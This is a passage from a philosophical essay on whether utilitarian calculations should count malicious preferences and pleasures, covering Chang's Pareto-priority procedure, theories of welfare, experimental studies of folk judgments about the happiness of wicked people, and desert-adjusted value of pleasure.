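The title of Barry's essay also alludes to a Graham Greene novel about Doctor Fischer, a rich man who gives expensive presents to guests who let him humiliate them. Suppose Fischer loses 4 units by giving a present and the guest gains 4 by receiving it. The guest loses 3 units from the humiliation, and Fischer gains 6 units of malicious pleasure. Overall, the guest gains 1 unit and Fischer gains 2. If his malicious pleasure isn't counted, the party lowers the total by 3, so a utilitarian who excluded it would want to stop the party even though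 everyone there prefers to go ahead.

This example requires only that one person enjoy another's humiliation enough to pay for it. Neither has to hate anyone the way Frank and Gus do. The legal theorist Richard Posner criticised utilitarians for assigning value to cruelty, but according to Chang he would allow such a bargain if the sadist paid his victims whatever they demanded. Greene's guests are rich and could easily stay at home. The consent of a hungry person who accepted the same offer because she had no other way to eat would be less reassuring. A utilitarian could count her hunger as a reason to help her without excluding anyone's preferences.

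### Chang's priority for the Pareto principle

Chang reconciles exclusion with the Pareto principle by giving the principle priority. His procedure first uses a restricted sum to find the best outcome. (He leaves out all external preferences, but the procedure works the same way if only malice is left out.) Everyone has a right to that outcome, but they can all agree to give it up. If they all prefer certain other outcomes, society picks the best of those by the restricted sum, and repeats this step until there is no other outcome that everyone prefers. This lets Frank and Gus have their bridge closed and Doctor Fischer hold his party.

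Chang shows how this still protects victims by adding a second decision to Sen's example. The prude and the lewd man must also divide a fixed amount of wealth, from which they would benefit equally. If the lewd man's malice counted in full, the utilitarian sum would favour giving him more than half. Chang's procedure begins with an equal division and with the lewd man reading the book. Both would rather the prude read it, so the prude gets the book, but the wealth stays equally divided. Malice can affect who reads the book because the prude agrees, but it can't reduce his share of the wealth. Vallentyne's rule offers a similar guarantee but uses full preferences to choose among the remaining options, whereas Chang's never lets malice decide between outcomes that everyone prefers to the starting point.

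Chang's view requires him to reject continuity. In Sen's case, Chang's procedure ranks redistribution above torture but ranks torture with a treat above redistribution, however small the treat. Kaplow and Shavell find it incredible that a peanut for each person could outweigh any amount of unfairness. They also compare a reform that leaves one person a penny better off with another that leaves her a penny worse off, where both are good for everyone else. They ask why fairness should matter only in the second case. Chang answers that the second case is the only one in which someone loses something to satisfy other people's hostile wishes.

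This is a good answer when a potential victim stands to lose, but it undermines Sen's original verdict. Sen's victim is indifferent between redistribution and torture, so she has no complaint about fairness. Chang says he could revise his procedure to rank outcomes equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, but then he would have to rank Sen's two outcomes equally, as a welfarist does. Someone who still insists that the torture is worse must think that sadistic pleasure makes an outcome bad even when the person who suffers doesn't object, and he won't consider a peanut a good reason to change his mind.

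Chang also has to let the ranking of two outcomes depend on whether a third is available. Suppose that *Lady Chatterley's Lover* exists only in a language the lewd man can't read. Then either the prude reads it or nobody does, and Chang's rule respects the prude's wish not to. If the lewd man then finds a dictionary, he could read the book himself, so the prude agrees to read it first. The dictionary has changed how the rule ranks the prude reading the book against nobody reading it, even though nobody uses the dictionary in either outcome.

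Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd. In their example, Bill is rich and everyone else is close to starvation. Society could make the others much better off by violating a trivial right of Bill's, at a cost to him of one cent. They argue that Chang would have to let Bill refuse. But if society could also choose a third arrangement that took far more from Bill without violating his right, Chang would approve the one-cent violation, because everyone including Bill would prefer it to the third arrangement. Chang replies that no reasonable standard of fairness would entitle Bill to keep the others starving in the first place. This answers the example of Bill but not the dictionary case, where Chang defends the result as a consequence of taking people's power to waive their rights seriously. That is a sensible description of how people bargain, but it is harder to believe that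 a dictionary nobody uses can change which outcome is better for society.

Chang's rule also seems to allow the 151 sadists to draw lots. He assesses uncertain actions by their expected results, and before the draw each of them expects to gain. To forbid it, he would have to hold that people can't waive some rights in advance, or require everyone's consent again after the draw.

These problems may seldom arise in a large society, because unanimity is so rare. Chang expects that at least one person will nearly always prefer the fair outcome, if only on moral grounds. One decent resident would break the hostile town's unanimity. A utilitarian who excluded malice but ignored Chang's refinement would therefore make almost the same public decisions as one who adopted it. The difference would matter mainly in small groups, such as two neighbours, or a host and his guests.

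### Preference autonomy

T. M. Scanlon, in a passage Chang quotes, sees no inconsistency in holding, as Harsanyi did, that a person's own wants decide what is good for him, while ignoring some of those wants. Someone who excludes antisocial preferences can accept that satisfying them would be good for the people who have them, and say only that these preferences "have no claim on us". Carl may be right that Dora's ruin would be good for him, but the rest of us can accept this and still have no reason to help him ruin her.

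This answers the charge when satisfying the malice would leave somebody else worse off, but not when a council keeps the bridge open for the sake of Frank and Gus. Each of them has weighed his own inconvenience against his pleasure at the other's, and prefers closure. Nobody else uses the bridge, so the council would be replacing each man's judgement about his own life with its own. Sen complained that Gibbard's solution always lets meddlesome preferences defeat personal ones. Chang replies that this happens only when the same person holds both and cares more about the meddlesome one. He therefore has good reason to confine exclusion to cases where people disagree.

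Autonomy is also a reason not to exclude too many kinds of preference. Dworkin would ignore even preferences about one's own life if they depended on moral or political views about other people. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling. The planner would see their time as partly wasted and have a reason to make them recycle less. Kaplow and Shavell give the similar case of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone but enjoys pleasing an audience. If that enjoyment didn't count, it might seem better for her to stay at home.

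Chang therefore counts people's preferences about their own lives, such as a wish not to encounter pornography, even when these come from moral convictions. Kaplow and Shavell reply that this would readmit the preference of a sadist who simply enjoys seeing suffering, since it too is about his own experience. If a convincing fake would satisfy him, a utilitarian can count that preference, since nobody has to suffer for it. If it wouldn't, Chang can exclude his further wish for real suffering and still count his preferences about his own life.

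## Is getting a malicious wish good for the person who has it?

Scanlon grants in his reply that Dora's ruin might be good for Carl. If it wouldn't be, a utilitarian who adds up how well people's lives go could give Carl's malice no weight without filtering out any preferences, because getting his wish would add nothing to his welfare. The utilitarian could also prefer redistribution to torture in Sen's case while remaining a welfarist.

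Whether this strategy works depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonists say it is pleasure, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Other philosophers think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are worth having whether or not we want them.

### Malicious pleasure

Hedonism doesn't support denying that getting a malicious wish is good for the person who has it. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham describes a man who acts from malice, envy or cruelty because he enjoys the thought of his adversary's pain. Bentham writes that even "this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good". He grants that it may be faint or short and must be impure, by which he means that pain is likely to follow. But until the bad consequences arrive, he thinks it is as good as any other pleasure that is no more intense.

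J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible pain, and is delighted. He asked whether this universe is better than one with nobody in it, or one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs and grieves. Smart preferred the deluded sadist's universe, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to hurt. He admitted that it is hard not to recoil from the sadist, but thought we do so because we associate sadism with harm. Cheese would disgust us too if we had received an electric shock whenever we tasted it as children. Smart thought we would feel better disposed towards sadists if their plots always backfired and did a great deal of good.

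Smart was arguing against G. E. Moore, who held that a pleasant state of mind can be bad in itself. Thomas Hurka, a later defender of this view, thinks the value of an attitude depends on its object, so pleasure in something evil, such as another person's pain, is a further evil. Smart represented Moore's view with algebra he admitted was rough. Slightly simplified, the value of an experience is (*x* + 1)*q*, where *x* is how pleasant it is and *q* stands for its other qualities. Smart didn't apply this to malice, but we can by setting *q* at −1. A malicious pleasure of 3 units, which Bentham would count as 3, is then worth −4 on Moore's view, and it becomes worse the more the sadist enjoys it.

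The pleasure may still be good *for the sadist*. As Smart points out, Moore would agree that the deluded sadist is happy. Moore and Hurka are judging how good it is that the pleasure exists, and a pleasure could make the world worse while making the sadist's own life better. So malice could still do Carl some good on their view. Their view supports subtracting malicious pleasure from the value of an outcome, which goes further than giving it zero weight. In the case of the 150 sadists, who gain 15 units between them while their victim loses 10, the total changes by +5 if their pleasure counts, by −10 if it doesn't, and by −25 if we subtract it. The last figure depends on something besides how well off people are, so a utilitarian who used it would no longer be a welfarist.

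### Wishes that come true

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple desire theory in order to defend it. It considers only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. If *S* is the set of a person's satisfied basic desires, *F* the set of frustrated ones, and $d_k$ the strength of desire *k*, then

$$\text{welfare} = \sum_{k \in S} d_k - \sum_{k \in F} d_k$$

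If Carl maliciously wants Dora's shop to close, he wants her loss for its own sake, so his wish is a basic desire and he benefits when it comes true. If he wants the shop to close only to get her customers, the closing itself does not benefit him.

Two features of Heathwood's theory reduce this benefit in some cases. First, a person benefits only if he still wants the thing when he gets it. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick complained that the things we most desire can turn to "dust and ashes" once we have them, and revenge may well be like this. If Carl has stopped caring by the time Dora boards up her windows, he gains nothing. Second, getting what one wants can be good in itself but bad on balance, as when a thirsty person drinks from a polluted river. Carl might lose his friends as a result of his victory.

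There is some evidence that more moral people are happier on average. Sun, Wu and Goodwin found that people whom others rated as more moral tended to report more happiness, according to Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*. This was true both among American undergraduates and among Chinese engineers rated by their teammates. But this tendency can't show that malice never benefits the person who has it. A particular sadist, for example, may have no friends whom malice could drive away.

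Heathwood accepts that getting a malicious wish can be good for the person who has it. He borrows the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a terrorist who hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and succeeds. Heathwood thinks this man is well off. It doesn't follow that his being well off is a good thing, or that anyone should let him carry on, and his life may rank very low in virtue or dignity. Heathwood adds that the case maddens us partly because such a horrible person is thriving, and we couldn't explain this injustice if he were doing badly. A critic might answer that we are angry because the terrorist *feels* good, but it would be odd to resent his having a feeling that did him no good.

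This defence saves the desire theory, but the utilitarian must still decide whether to count malicious preferences. Heathwood thinks that a person's welfare gives that person a reason to act, while other people's reasons depend on how good the outcome is. How good it is may depend on whether the welfare comes from a base source. A utilitarian who agreed would need to filter welfare by its source after working it out for each person and before adding it up.

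Heathwood defends the simple theory against this objection, but he thinks the theory is probably false because it counts desires about things remote from a person's life. In the standard example, from Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger on a train and hope that he recovers from an illness. He later does, but you never hear of it. In a malicious version, Carl takes a dislike to the stranger and hopes that he fails. It is hard to see how Carl's life goes better if the man goes bankrupt years later in another country. A desire theorist who excludes remote desires therefore also excludes some malice, without making any moral judgement about it. But the theorist excludes just as much kindness, and still has to count Carl's hatred of Dora, whose shop he walks past every day.

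### Would malice survive full information?

Many philosophers think that only corrected desires bear on a person's good. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, called the objection to counting people's actual desires "overwhelming". He preferred informed desires, which people form by appreciating what the things they want are really like. Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test, cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. He considered any desire that this would extinguish irrational.

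Brandt's test can remove desires for things that people want for their own sake. *On Preferences and Promises* (Regan 1985) gives the example of a woman who wants artistic achievement, but only because as a child she misjudged how to please her parents or how much doing so mattered. Some hatred has a similar history. A man whose father told him lies about the family next door might stop hating them if he went over the facts often enough.

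But the test doesn't guarantee that malice will disappear. Most people who vividly imagined a victim's pain would probably lose any wish to cause it, but Edgar, the calm sadist, would enjoy imagining it. Learning more facts can also make hatred worse, as when a man discovers that the friend he had half forgiven also informed on him to the police. And if cognitive psychotherapy works by undoing early training, it could undo kindness as well, since many people learned to care about strangers in order to please their parents. We could guarantee that malice fails the test only by stipulating that a fully rational person is kind, and Harsanyi had good reason not to do that.

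Suppose Carl hasn't had the therapy, but it would end his hatred of Dora. On Brandt's test, Dora's ruin would do Carl no good, even though he wants it more than anything. Regan asks why the preferences a person would have after therapy should matter more than the ones he has. If Carl would wish Dora well after therapy, what good does her success do him while he still hates her?

One reply is that Carl ought to have the therapy first. Regan asks why, if satisfying preferences is the fundamental good. The obvious answer is that misguided desires often bring no pleasure when we satisfy them, so Carl would be happier without his. Regan objects that corrected desires may be harder to satisfy than the old ones. Carl might, for example, come to long for a reconciliation with Dora, who won't speak to him. Regan also objects that the answer treats enjoyment as the real good, although people adopted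 the preference theory because they thought good experiences couldn't be all that mattered. Regan himself thinks we should deliberate about what we ultimately want, and may even have a duty to, but he argues that a preference theorist can't explain why.

He doesn't object to correcting mistakes about means. If Jones wants to go to Chicago only to see Brown, and Brown has moved to Los Angeles, Jones has no real interest in going to Chicago. A utilitarian can therefore still ignore a hostile wish based on a false rumour if the person only wants to stop someone he believes is dangerous, but it is harder to ignore a hatred that began with a rumour and has become an end in itself.

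### Things worth enjoying

Some theorists think that certain things, perhaps including friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure, are good for people whether or not they want them. Malice won't be on the list, but Edgar can get several of the listed goods through it. He enjoys humiliating people, and doing it well takes skill, patience and close knowledge of the victim. To deny that he benefits, a theorist has to count only innocent pleasures and decent achievements as good for him.

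A hybrid theory does this in a more principled way. As *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains, hybrid theorists hold that a thing benefits a person only if it has objective value and he has a favourable attitude to it. Requiring a favourable attitude avoids the conclusion that a man's life is going well when he cares about nothing in it, and requiring objective value avoids the problem of defective desires. In one version, a person's life goes well when he enjoys things that are worth enjoying. The neighbour's suffering isn't worth enjoying, so Edgar gains nothing from it.

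If a theorist denies that Edgar benefits from his neighbour's suffering because it is bad for her, the theorist is using a fact about her to decide what is good for him. This builds the exclusion of malicious wishes into the definition of welfare. That may be correct, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that other people's interests limit what can benefit Edgar, since that is the point in dispute.

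He could instead use a standard of worth that doesn't mention victims, but that would probably exclude too much. Heathwood discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants only to count blades of grass in park squares and on lawns. If the man gains nothing from counting because it is pointless, a planner who paved over the lawns would not harm him. Heathwood thinks that stopping him would harm him, and most preference utilitarians would agree, since they want to avoid telling people what is worth wanting.

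The philosopher Bloomfield tries to show, without begging the question, that morality is necessary for happiness. He defines his moral terms as neutrally as he can and connects morality to happiness through self-respect. Edgar is a hard case for this argument because he is thoroughly pleased with himself. Bloomfield would have to say that this isn't genuine self-respect, and it is difficult to explain why without mentioning how Edgar treats other people. The conclusion is also stronger than a utilitarian who excludes malice needs. If only moral people can be happy, Edgar may get little good even from his dinner and his holidays, which that utilitarian wants to count in full.

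### Do people think the wicked are happy?

Philippa Foot denied that a Nazi commandant who thoroughly enjoyed his work in a death camp could be happy. Smart thought that "happy" mainly describes a person's contentment and enjoyment but also expresses some approval of them. If they are right about how people use the word, that lends some support to the idea that malice can't benefit anyone.

Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017), in *True Happiness*, tested whether moral character affects how happy we judge someone to be. They described people who felt good, rarely felt bad and were highly satisfied with their lives. Some participants read about a nurse who gave sick children vitamins, and others read that she poisoned them. Across three such characters, participants asked whether the person was happy gave an average of 6.34 out of 7 for the good versions and 5.44 for the bad ones. The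 gap remained when participants saw both versions side by side (6.48 and 5.63), and academics who study happiness answered no differently from anyone else. In a later experiment, participants agreed almost equally that the good and bad characters "felt good" (6.60 and 6.57), but still rated the bad ones as less happy. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the everyday concept of happiness is partly moral.

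People don't simply rate someone as less happy the more immoral he is. In another experiment, a white supremacist terrorist scored 5.74 for happiness, while a shallow man who lied and used people scored only 5.23. Even the bad characters in the first experiment scored well above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought they were happy.

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the morality out of happiness*, reanalysed the side-by-side ratings and found that 67% of participants had rated the good and bad versions as equally happy. The remaining third produced the difference in the averages. Half of the participants gave equal ratings to an uncle who read to his niece and one who raped her, and many of the others explained that the second man must be mentally ill. About 80% gave equal ratings to the kind nurse and the nurse who poisons children. The second nurse is the most relevant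 case because she is very close to being a sadist. The description says that she feels good *because* she poisons children and that she likes to think about it as she falls asleep. Most people who accepted that description thought she was as happy as the kind nurse.

Kneer and Haybron then wrote scenarios that were less likely to suggest mental illness, such as a cheerful slaveholder and an equally cheerful doctor in the early 1800s. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters as equally happy. Prinzing and Fredrickson (2023), in *No Peace for the Wicked*, offer an explanation that fits this result. They found that people expect immorality to disturb inner harmony. When the researchers described immoral characters as at peace with themselves, participants no longer thought that these characters had fewer positive feelings.

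Happiness and welfare may differ, but in *The folk concept of the good life*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) also asked 283 participants whether each character was "doing well" and "leads a good life". Roughly three quarters thought the bad character was doing just as well as the good one, but only a small minority thought he was leading an equally good life. The average gap between the good and bad characters was 0.43 standard deviations for doing well and 1.02 for a good life. This resembles Heathwood's distinction between how well off the terrorist is and how his life ranks in other ways. Popular opinion can't settle what welfare is, and the slaveholder is closer to indifferent than malicious, because he pays little attention to his slaves. But these results make it hard to claim that, on the common-sense view, wicked people don't benefit at all.

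### An amused sadist and a joyless hater

Yew-Kwang Ng, a hedonist about what is ultimately good, takes a middle position. He distinguishes "minding" how another person fares, which affects one's own happiness, from "concerning", which affects only what one prefers. He proposes counting malice of the first kind but not the second.

He ignores bare concern because including it leads to double counting. In his example, a woman's utility is her own happiness plus half of a man's. Under one option the man has 2 units of happiness and the woman has 7, and under another he has 6 and she has 2. The first option has more happiness, by 9 to 8. If her concern for him is also counted, the second has the higher total, by 11 to 10, but only because his happiness is counted one and a half times. Counting bare malice causes the opposite mistake. If her utility were her own happiness minus half of the man's,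 the total would include only half of his happiness.

Some economists have told Ng that bare concern can't exist, because anyone who chooses another person's good must be happier for doing so. He replies with a story in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first brings you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second brings you 999 trillion and makes everyone else happy. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt can't reduce your happiness. Ng thinks most people would press the second button. A joyless hater would likewise give up a trillion units to send his enemy to hell, knowing that he would never remember having done it.

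Suppose a sadist who enjoys a victim's loss and a hater who takes no pleasure in it each have a coefficient of concern of −0.5 toward the victim. If the victim loses 10 units of self-regarding welfare, each man gains 5 units of preference satisfaction, but only the sadist is happier.

| Who wants the harm | Change in total at full weight | Ng's rule | Zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amused sadist | −5 | −5 | −10 |
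| Joyless hater | −5 | −10 | −10 |

Ng's rule therefore protects the hater's victim completely, but it protects the sadist's victim no better than counting malicious preferences at full weight does. In a crowd of 150 people who each have a coefficient of −0.01, the victim's welfare has a weight of 0.1 if 90 of them would enjoy her suffering, and −0.2 if 120 would.

On the simple desire theory, the two men gain equally, provided that the hater finds out or remote desires count. Heathwood later proposed a narrower theory in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* He thinks that being genuinely attracted to something bears on welfare, but merely being disposed to pursue it does not. A man who keeps up a family feud only out of duty would then gain nothing from winning it. One who found his enemy's ruin deeply appealing might still gain something, even if it gave him no joy.

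Ng argues for counting feelings by imagining two people who draw lots to decide which must die. One is single and has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who would grieve. Other things being equal, most people would hope that the one with relatives survives, and Ng thinks they are right, because grief is real suffering. But suppose that nobody would grieve for either person, and that one has ten enemies who would be delighted by her death. By the same reasoning, we should hope that she loses the draw. Few people would hope for that, so the argument from grief doesn't extend to malicious pleasure.

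### The frustrated sadist

The argument from grief may still apply to malicious pain. A sadist whose victim escapes may be miserable, and his misery is bad for him on almost any theory. Hedonists count it as pain. In Heathwood's simple theory, a frustrated desire counts against a person as much as a satisfied one counts in his favour. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (2022), he asks what the bad counterpart of satisfaction is. Two obvious candidates are not getting what one wants and getting what one is averse to. A sadist who can't find a victim suffers the first, and a man who can't bear to see Dora prosper suffers both. Even a hybrid theorist, who may say that only worthwhile enjoyments are good for us, should count such misery, since he can hardly say that pain is bad for us only when we have a worthwhile reason for it.

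Malice can affect the utilitarian sum even if satisfying it benefits no one, because frustrating it can make people miserable. Suppose that 150 people gain nothing from a victim's suffering, but each is 0.1 units more miserable while she is free. Freeing her makes her 10 units better off and the others 15 units worse off in total, so the sum is still higher if she suffers.

A utilitarian could also ignore the distress people feel when their malicious wishes are frustrated, but then he would have no reason to relieve it harmlessly. Ng says of Harsanyi's compulsive hand-washer that curing him is good, but until someone does, taking away his water would only make him more uncomfortable. With a sadist, we want a rule that favours relieving his distress as long as this can be done without harming anyone else. Suppose that Edgar suffers 5 units of distress when he has to leave his neighbour alone,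 and that an absorbing game would take his mind off her. Humiliating her would relieve him just as well but cause her 4 units of distress.

| Outcome | All feelings count | Malicious feelings ignored | Distress counts, but not relief through harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgar is frustrated | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Edgar plays the game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edgar humiliates her | −4 | −4 | −9 |

If all feelings count, the game is best, but when no game is available, humiliating the neighbour beats leaving Edgar frustrated. If malicious feelings don't count, humiliating her is no longer better than leaving him frustrated, but there is also no reason to find him a game. The rule in the last column gives the right order by scoring Edgar at −5 when he humiliates her, as if he were still in distress, although by then he feels fine. That score can't measure his welfare, so a utilitarian who uses it is still filtering.

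## Should the pleasures of wrongdoers count for less?

The rule that ranked Edgar's options correctly scored him at −5 after he had humiliated his neighbour, although by then he felt fine. Some philosophers defend adjustments like this on more general grounds. They think that the value of a pleasure depends on whether it is deserved as well as on how large it is. In the simplest version, a pleasure adds this much value to an outcome:

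$$V = d \times h$$

Here *h* is the amount of pleasure and *d* is a desert factor, which is 1 for a fully deserved pleasure. The same factor can apply to pain, for which *h* is negative.

| Desert factor | Value of 10 units of pleasure | Value of 10 units of pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −5 | 5 |

If a wrongdoer's pleasure is multiplied by 0.5, it is still good, so a utilitarian would provide it if nobody else lost anything by it. If the factor is zero, the utilitarian has no reason to provide or prevent it. If the factor is negative, the more the wrongdoer enjoys himself, the worse the outcome. Reducing his enjoyment would then improve the outcome even if nobody else gained, and so would causing him pain.

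### The person's desert and the object's

Fred Feldman proposed adjusting the value of pleasure for desert to answer the objection that utilitarians ignore justice. In *Adjusting utility for justice*, first published in 1995, Feldman (1997) imagines two groups. The Haves have always enjoyed themselves, using goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots have suffered all their lives and remained decent. Some new goods can go to either group and would produce the same amount of pleasure in each. If that amount is 10 units and the Haves' pleasure is multiplied by 0.5 because they deserve less, the Have Nots should get the goods, since their pleasure counts for 10 and the Haves' for 5.

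This example doesn't isolate desert, because the Have Nots are also much worse off. A welfarist who gives priority to the worse off would choose them regardless of how anyone had behaved. Kagan (2005) gives a cleaner case in *The Geometry of Desert*. An explosion in a factory leaves Amos and Boris in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If neither man is at fault, we should toss a coin. If Boris's negligence caused the explosion, most of us would give the dose to Amos.

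Kagan represents this with a "culpability multiplier", which might be 1 for a blameless person, 0.8 for a slightly culpable one and 0.3 for a vicious one. The more culpable person can still come first if he has more at stake. Fifteen units for someone with a multiplier of 0.6 are worth 9, while ten units for someone with a multiplier of 0.8 are worth 8. Those Kagan calls moderates think that nobody deserves to suffer, so they never let the multiplier go below zero. Retributivists allow negative multipliers for people who are vicious enough.

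These factors depend on who is having the pleasure. One could look instead at what the person enjoys. Feldman's 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life* treats pleasure as an attitude toward something, so one could adjust a pleasure's value according to whether that thing deserves to be enjoyed. Feldman offers this adjustment to critics who think that malicious or base pleasures can't make a life good, but he doesn't adopt it because he suspects that they are projecting their own tastes onto the people in their examples. He does adjust for what people deserve when he judges whole worlds instead of single lives.

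W. D. Ross accepted both restrictions. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he held that we have a duty to upset distributions of happiness that don't match people's merit, and that pleasure is good only "with certain limitations". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he thought a pleasure was good only if it was not undeserved and was not a pleasure in lust, cruelty or the misfortune of others. Ross later explained that other people's pleasure is good because it is right for us to take satisfaction in it, which is not true of cruel or undeserved pleasures. This resembles Harsanyi's argument from goodwill, but Harsanyi would ignore only a wrongdoer's ill will, while Ross would also ignore the wrongdoer's harmless but undeserved pleasures.

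### Four test cases

The two versions often disagree about the same pleasure.

| Who is enjoying what | Adjusting for the person | Adjusting for the object |
|---|---|---|
| A sadist who has never harmed anyone, watching film of real accidents | Full value, if desert depends on conduct | Little, no or negative value |
| A reformed robber, listening to music | Reduced value, unless reform restores his desert | Full value |
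| A thief, drinking stolen wine | Reduced value | Full value for the taste, less for the theft |
| A crowd, watching a deserved punishment | Full value | Depends on what the crowd enjoys |

The harmless sadist has done nothing to lower his desert. Kagan assumes that desert depends on virtue and vice, so he might still give the sadist a multiplier of 0.8 for his cruel tastes, but that multiplier would reduce the value of the sadist's breakfast as much as that of the film. Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, describes a sadistic superhero who enjoys hurting criminals but never hurts them more than he must. His record is excellent, so his cruel pleasure would count in full if we adjusted only for the person. Law thinks it counterintuitive that this pleasure makes the world better. Adjusting for the object of the pleasure, meaning what it is taken in, avoids that result in both cases.

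Harsanyi's exclusion also seems right about the reformed robber who spends an evening enjoying music. It applies only to the hostile part of a person, and there is nothing wrong with enjoying music, so his pleasure would count in full. Adjusting for the person may halve the value of his evening because of what he did twenty years ago.

The value of the thief's pleasure depends on how we describe it. He may enjoy the taste of the wine, which deserves to be enjoyed, or the thought of the owner searching for it, which doesn't. Adjusting for his bad conduct reduces the value of both pleasures, but it also reduces the value of his pleasure in wine he bought honestly. The problem seems to be that he has no right to this bottle. In Feldman's example, the Have Nots are the rightful owners of the things the Haves enjoy, which suggests that desert could depend on ownership as well as conduct. The thief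 could then have a low factor for the stolen wine and a higher one for his own. But a utilitarian may not need this adjustment, because the owner's loss already counts against the theft. A discount changes the verdict only if the thief's gain would otherwise outweigh all the harm he does.

The crowd is the most awkward case for anyone who adjusts for the person, because giving an offender's welfare less weight makes it easier to justify sacrificing him to a crowd. Suppose that an offender suffers 10 units, and that 80 blameless onlookers, each with a coefficient of −0.01 toward him, gain 8 units between them. Setting aside deterrence and other benefits, the punishment lowers the ordinary total by 2. If the offender's factor is 0.5, his suffering counts as only 5, and the punishment raises the adjusted total by 3. The number of onlookers needed to offset his suffering falls from 100 to 50.

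Adjusting a pleasure's value for its object gives no clear answer when onlookers enjoy an offender's punishment, because they may be glad that justice is being done or may simply enjoy watching the offender suffer. Many probably feel both and couldn't say how much of each.

### How much someone deserves

Kagan uses the multiplier only as a first approximation. He imagines Dorian, who is vicious enough to have a multiplier of −0.3. Each extra unit of Dorian's suffering would then make things 0.3 units better from the standpoint of desert, however much he had already suffered. Kagan thinks even retributivists should reject this, because at some point Dorian will have suffered enough.

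He therefore supposes that each person deserves a particular level of well-being and that, as far as desert is concerned, the outcome gets worse the further the person is from that level in either direction. On a graph this looks like a mountain that peaks at the level the person deserves. Suppose the reformed robber deserves 40 units of well-being over his life, but a long prison sentence has left him with 20. A concert that gives him 10 more brings him closer to what he deserves, so his record is no reason to discount it. If he already had 50, the same concert would take him further from what he deserves.

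*Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) distinguishes two ways of adjusting for desert. An adjustment for merit depends on how deserving a person is, while an adjustment for fit depends on how closely what he gets matches what he deserves. The two can conflict. If a saint already has everything she deserves, an adjustment for merit gives extra value to her next pleasure, but an adjustment for fit may count it as excessive. The article rejects both, and a combination of them, partly because justice also requires us to compare what different people get.

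Kagan adds that the slopes of the mountain should vary with virtue. For a very vicious person, it is worse to have more well-being than he deserves than to have less. In a review of Kagan's 2012 book *The Geometry of Desert*, Hurka (2014) replies that many people will think it a greater injustice to punish even a bad person too much than to punish him too little. Hurka suggests that Kagan could answer that excessive suffering seems worse because suffering is also bad in itself. Kagan can say this because his graphs measure only the value that comes from desert. Someone who treats *d* × *h* as the whole value of a pain does not count the badness of suffering separately, and so has little to weigh against a crowd's wish that an offender suffer more than he deserves.

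### Is the adjusted value still welfare?

An obvious objection is that the adjusted value no longer measures how well off anyone is. Law imagines three people near a public torture session: a good man who is sickened by it, a sadist who enjoys it, and an equally cruel sadist who walks past without noticing. Law is willing to grant that the good man is best off, since he has sources of happiness that the other two lack. But he thinks the sadist who missed the torture is worse off than the one who saw it, because he has the same bad character without the pleasure.

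Law supposes that both sadists are already so hardened that one more session makes no difference, to answer the objection that watching harms the second man by making him crueller. If Law is right, a sadist who gets 10 units of pleasure is 10 units better off, however much his pleasure counts in the sum.

Feldman can accept this because he distinguishes the value of a life from the value of a world, and adjusts for the person's desert only when judging worlds. The reviewer of *Pleasure and the Good Life* objects that he gives up something hedonists had always insisted on, that the value of a world depends only on the value of the lives in it. Feldman maintains that all his adjusted theories still deserve to be called hedonism. Even if they do, someone who ranks worlds this way isn't a welfarist.

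One can also treat happiness and desert as separate values. Hurka describes desert as arising from the combination of happiness and virtue in one life. Suppose that 10 units of pleasure for Dorian are worth 10 as happiness and −3 as desert. The total is 7, so it is still better overall that he has the pleasure. This leaves the measure of welfare intact, but it openly adds a second value to the one that utilitarians count.

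Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, rejects the adjustment and argues that pleasures are good even when they are undeserved or taken in bad objects. He points out that if something has intrinsic value, so does any perfect duplicate of it. If an innocent person's pleasure in a meal is intrinsically good, then an exactly similar pleasure must be just as good when the worst tyrant has it. A defender of desert can agree that the pleasure is good in itself but hold that the tyrant's having it is bad, by appealing to what Moore called an organic whole, whose value can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For malicious pleasures, the defender can also reply that if pleasure is an attitude toward an object, delight in someone's agony and delight in a meal aren't exactly similar, however alike they feel.

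### Who decides what people deserve?

Desert factors threaten to be circular, as Nelson's legitimate interests did. We can't give the thief a lower factor until we know that he did wrong, and a utilitarian can't work that out without already knowing everyone's factor. *Justicized consequentialism* makes a related criticism of Feldman, that he answers the objection from justice only by presupposing moral constraints that don't come from the value of outcomes.

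A utilitarian could try to escape the circle by calculating people's desert from ordinary, unadjusted welfare, but then someone could deserve less happiness for doing the right thing. Suppose someone takes something worth 15 units to one of the Haves and gives it to a Have Not, who gains 10. The ordinary total falls by 5, so the act counts as wrongdoing and lowers the taker's desert. But if the Have's loss is multiplied by 0.5, the adjusted total rises by 2.5, so the act was right.

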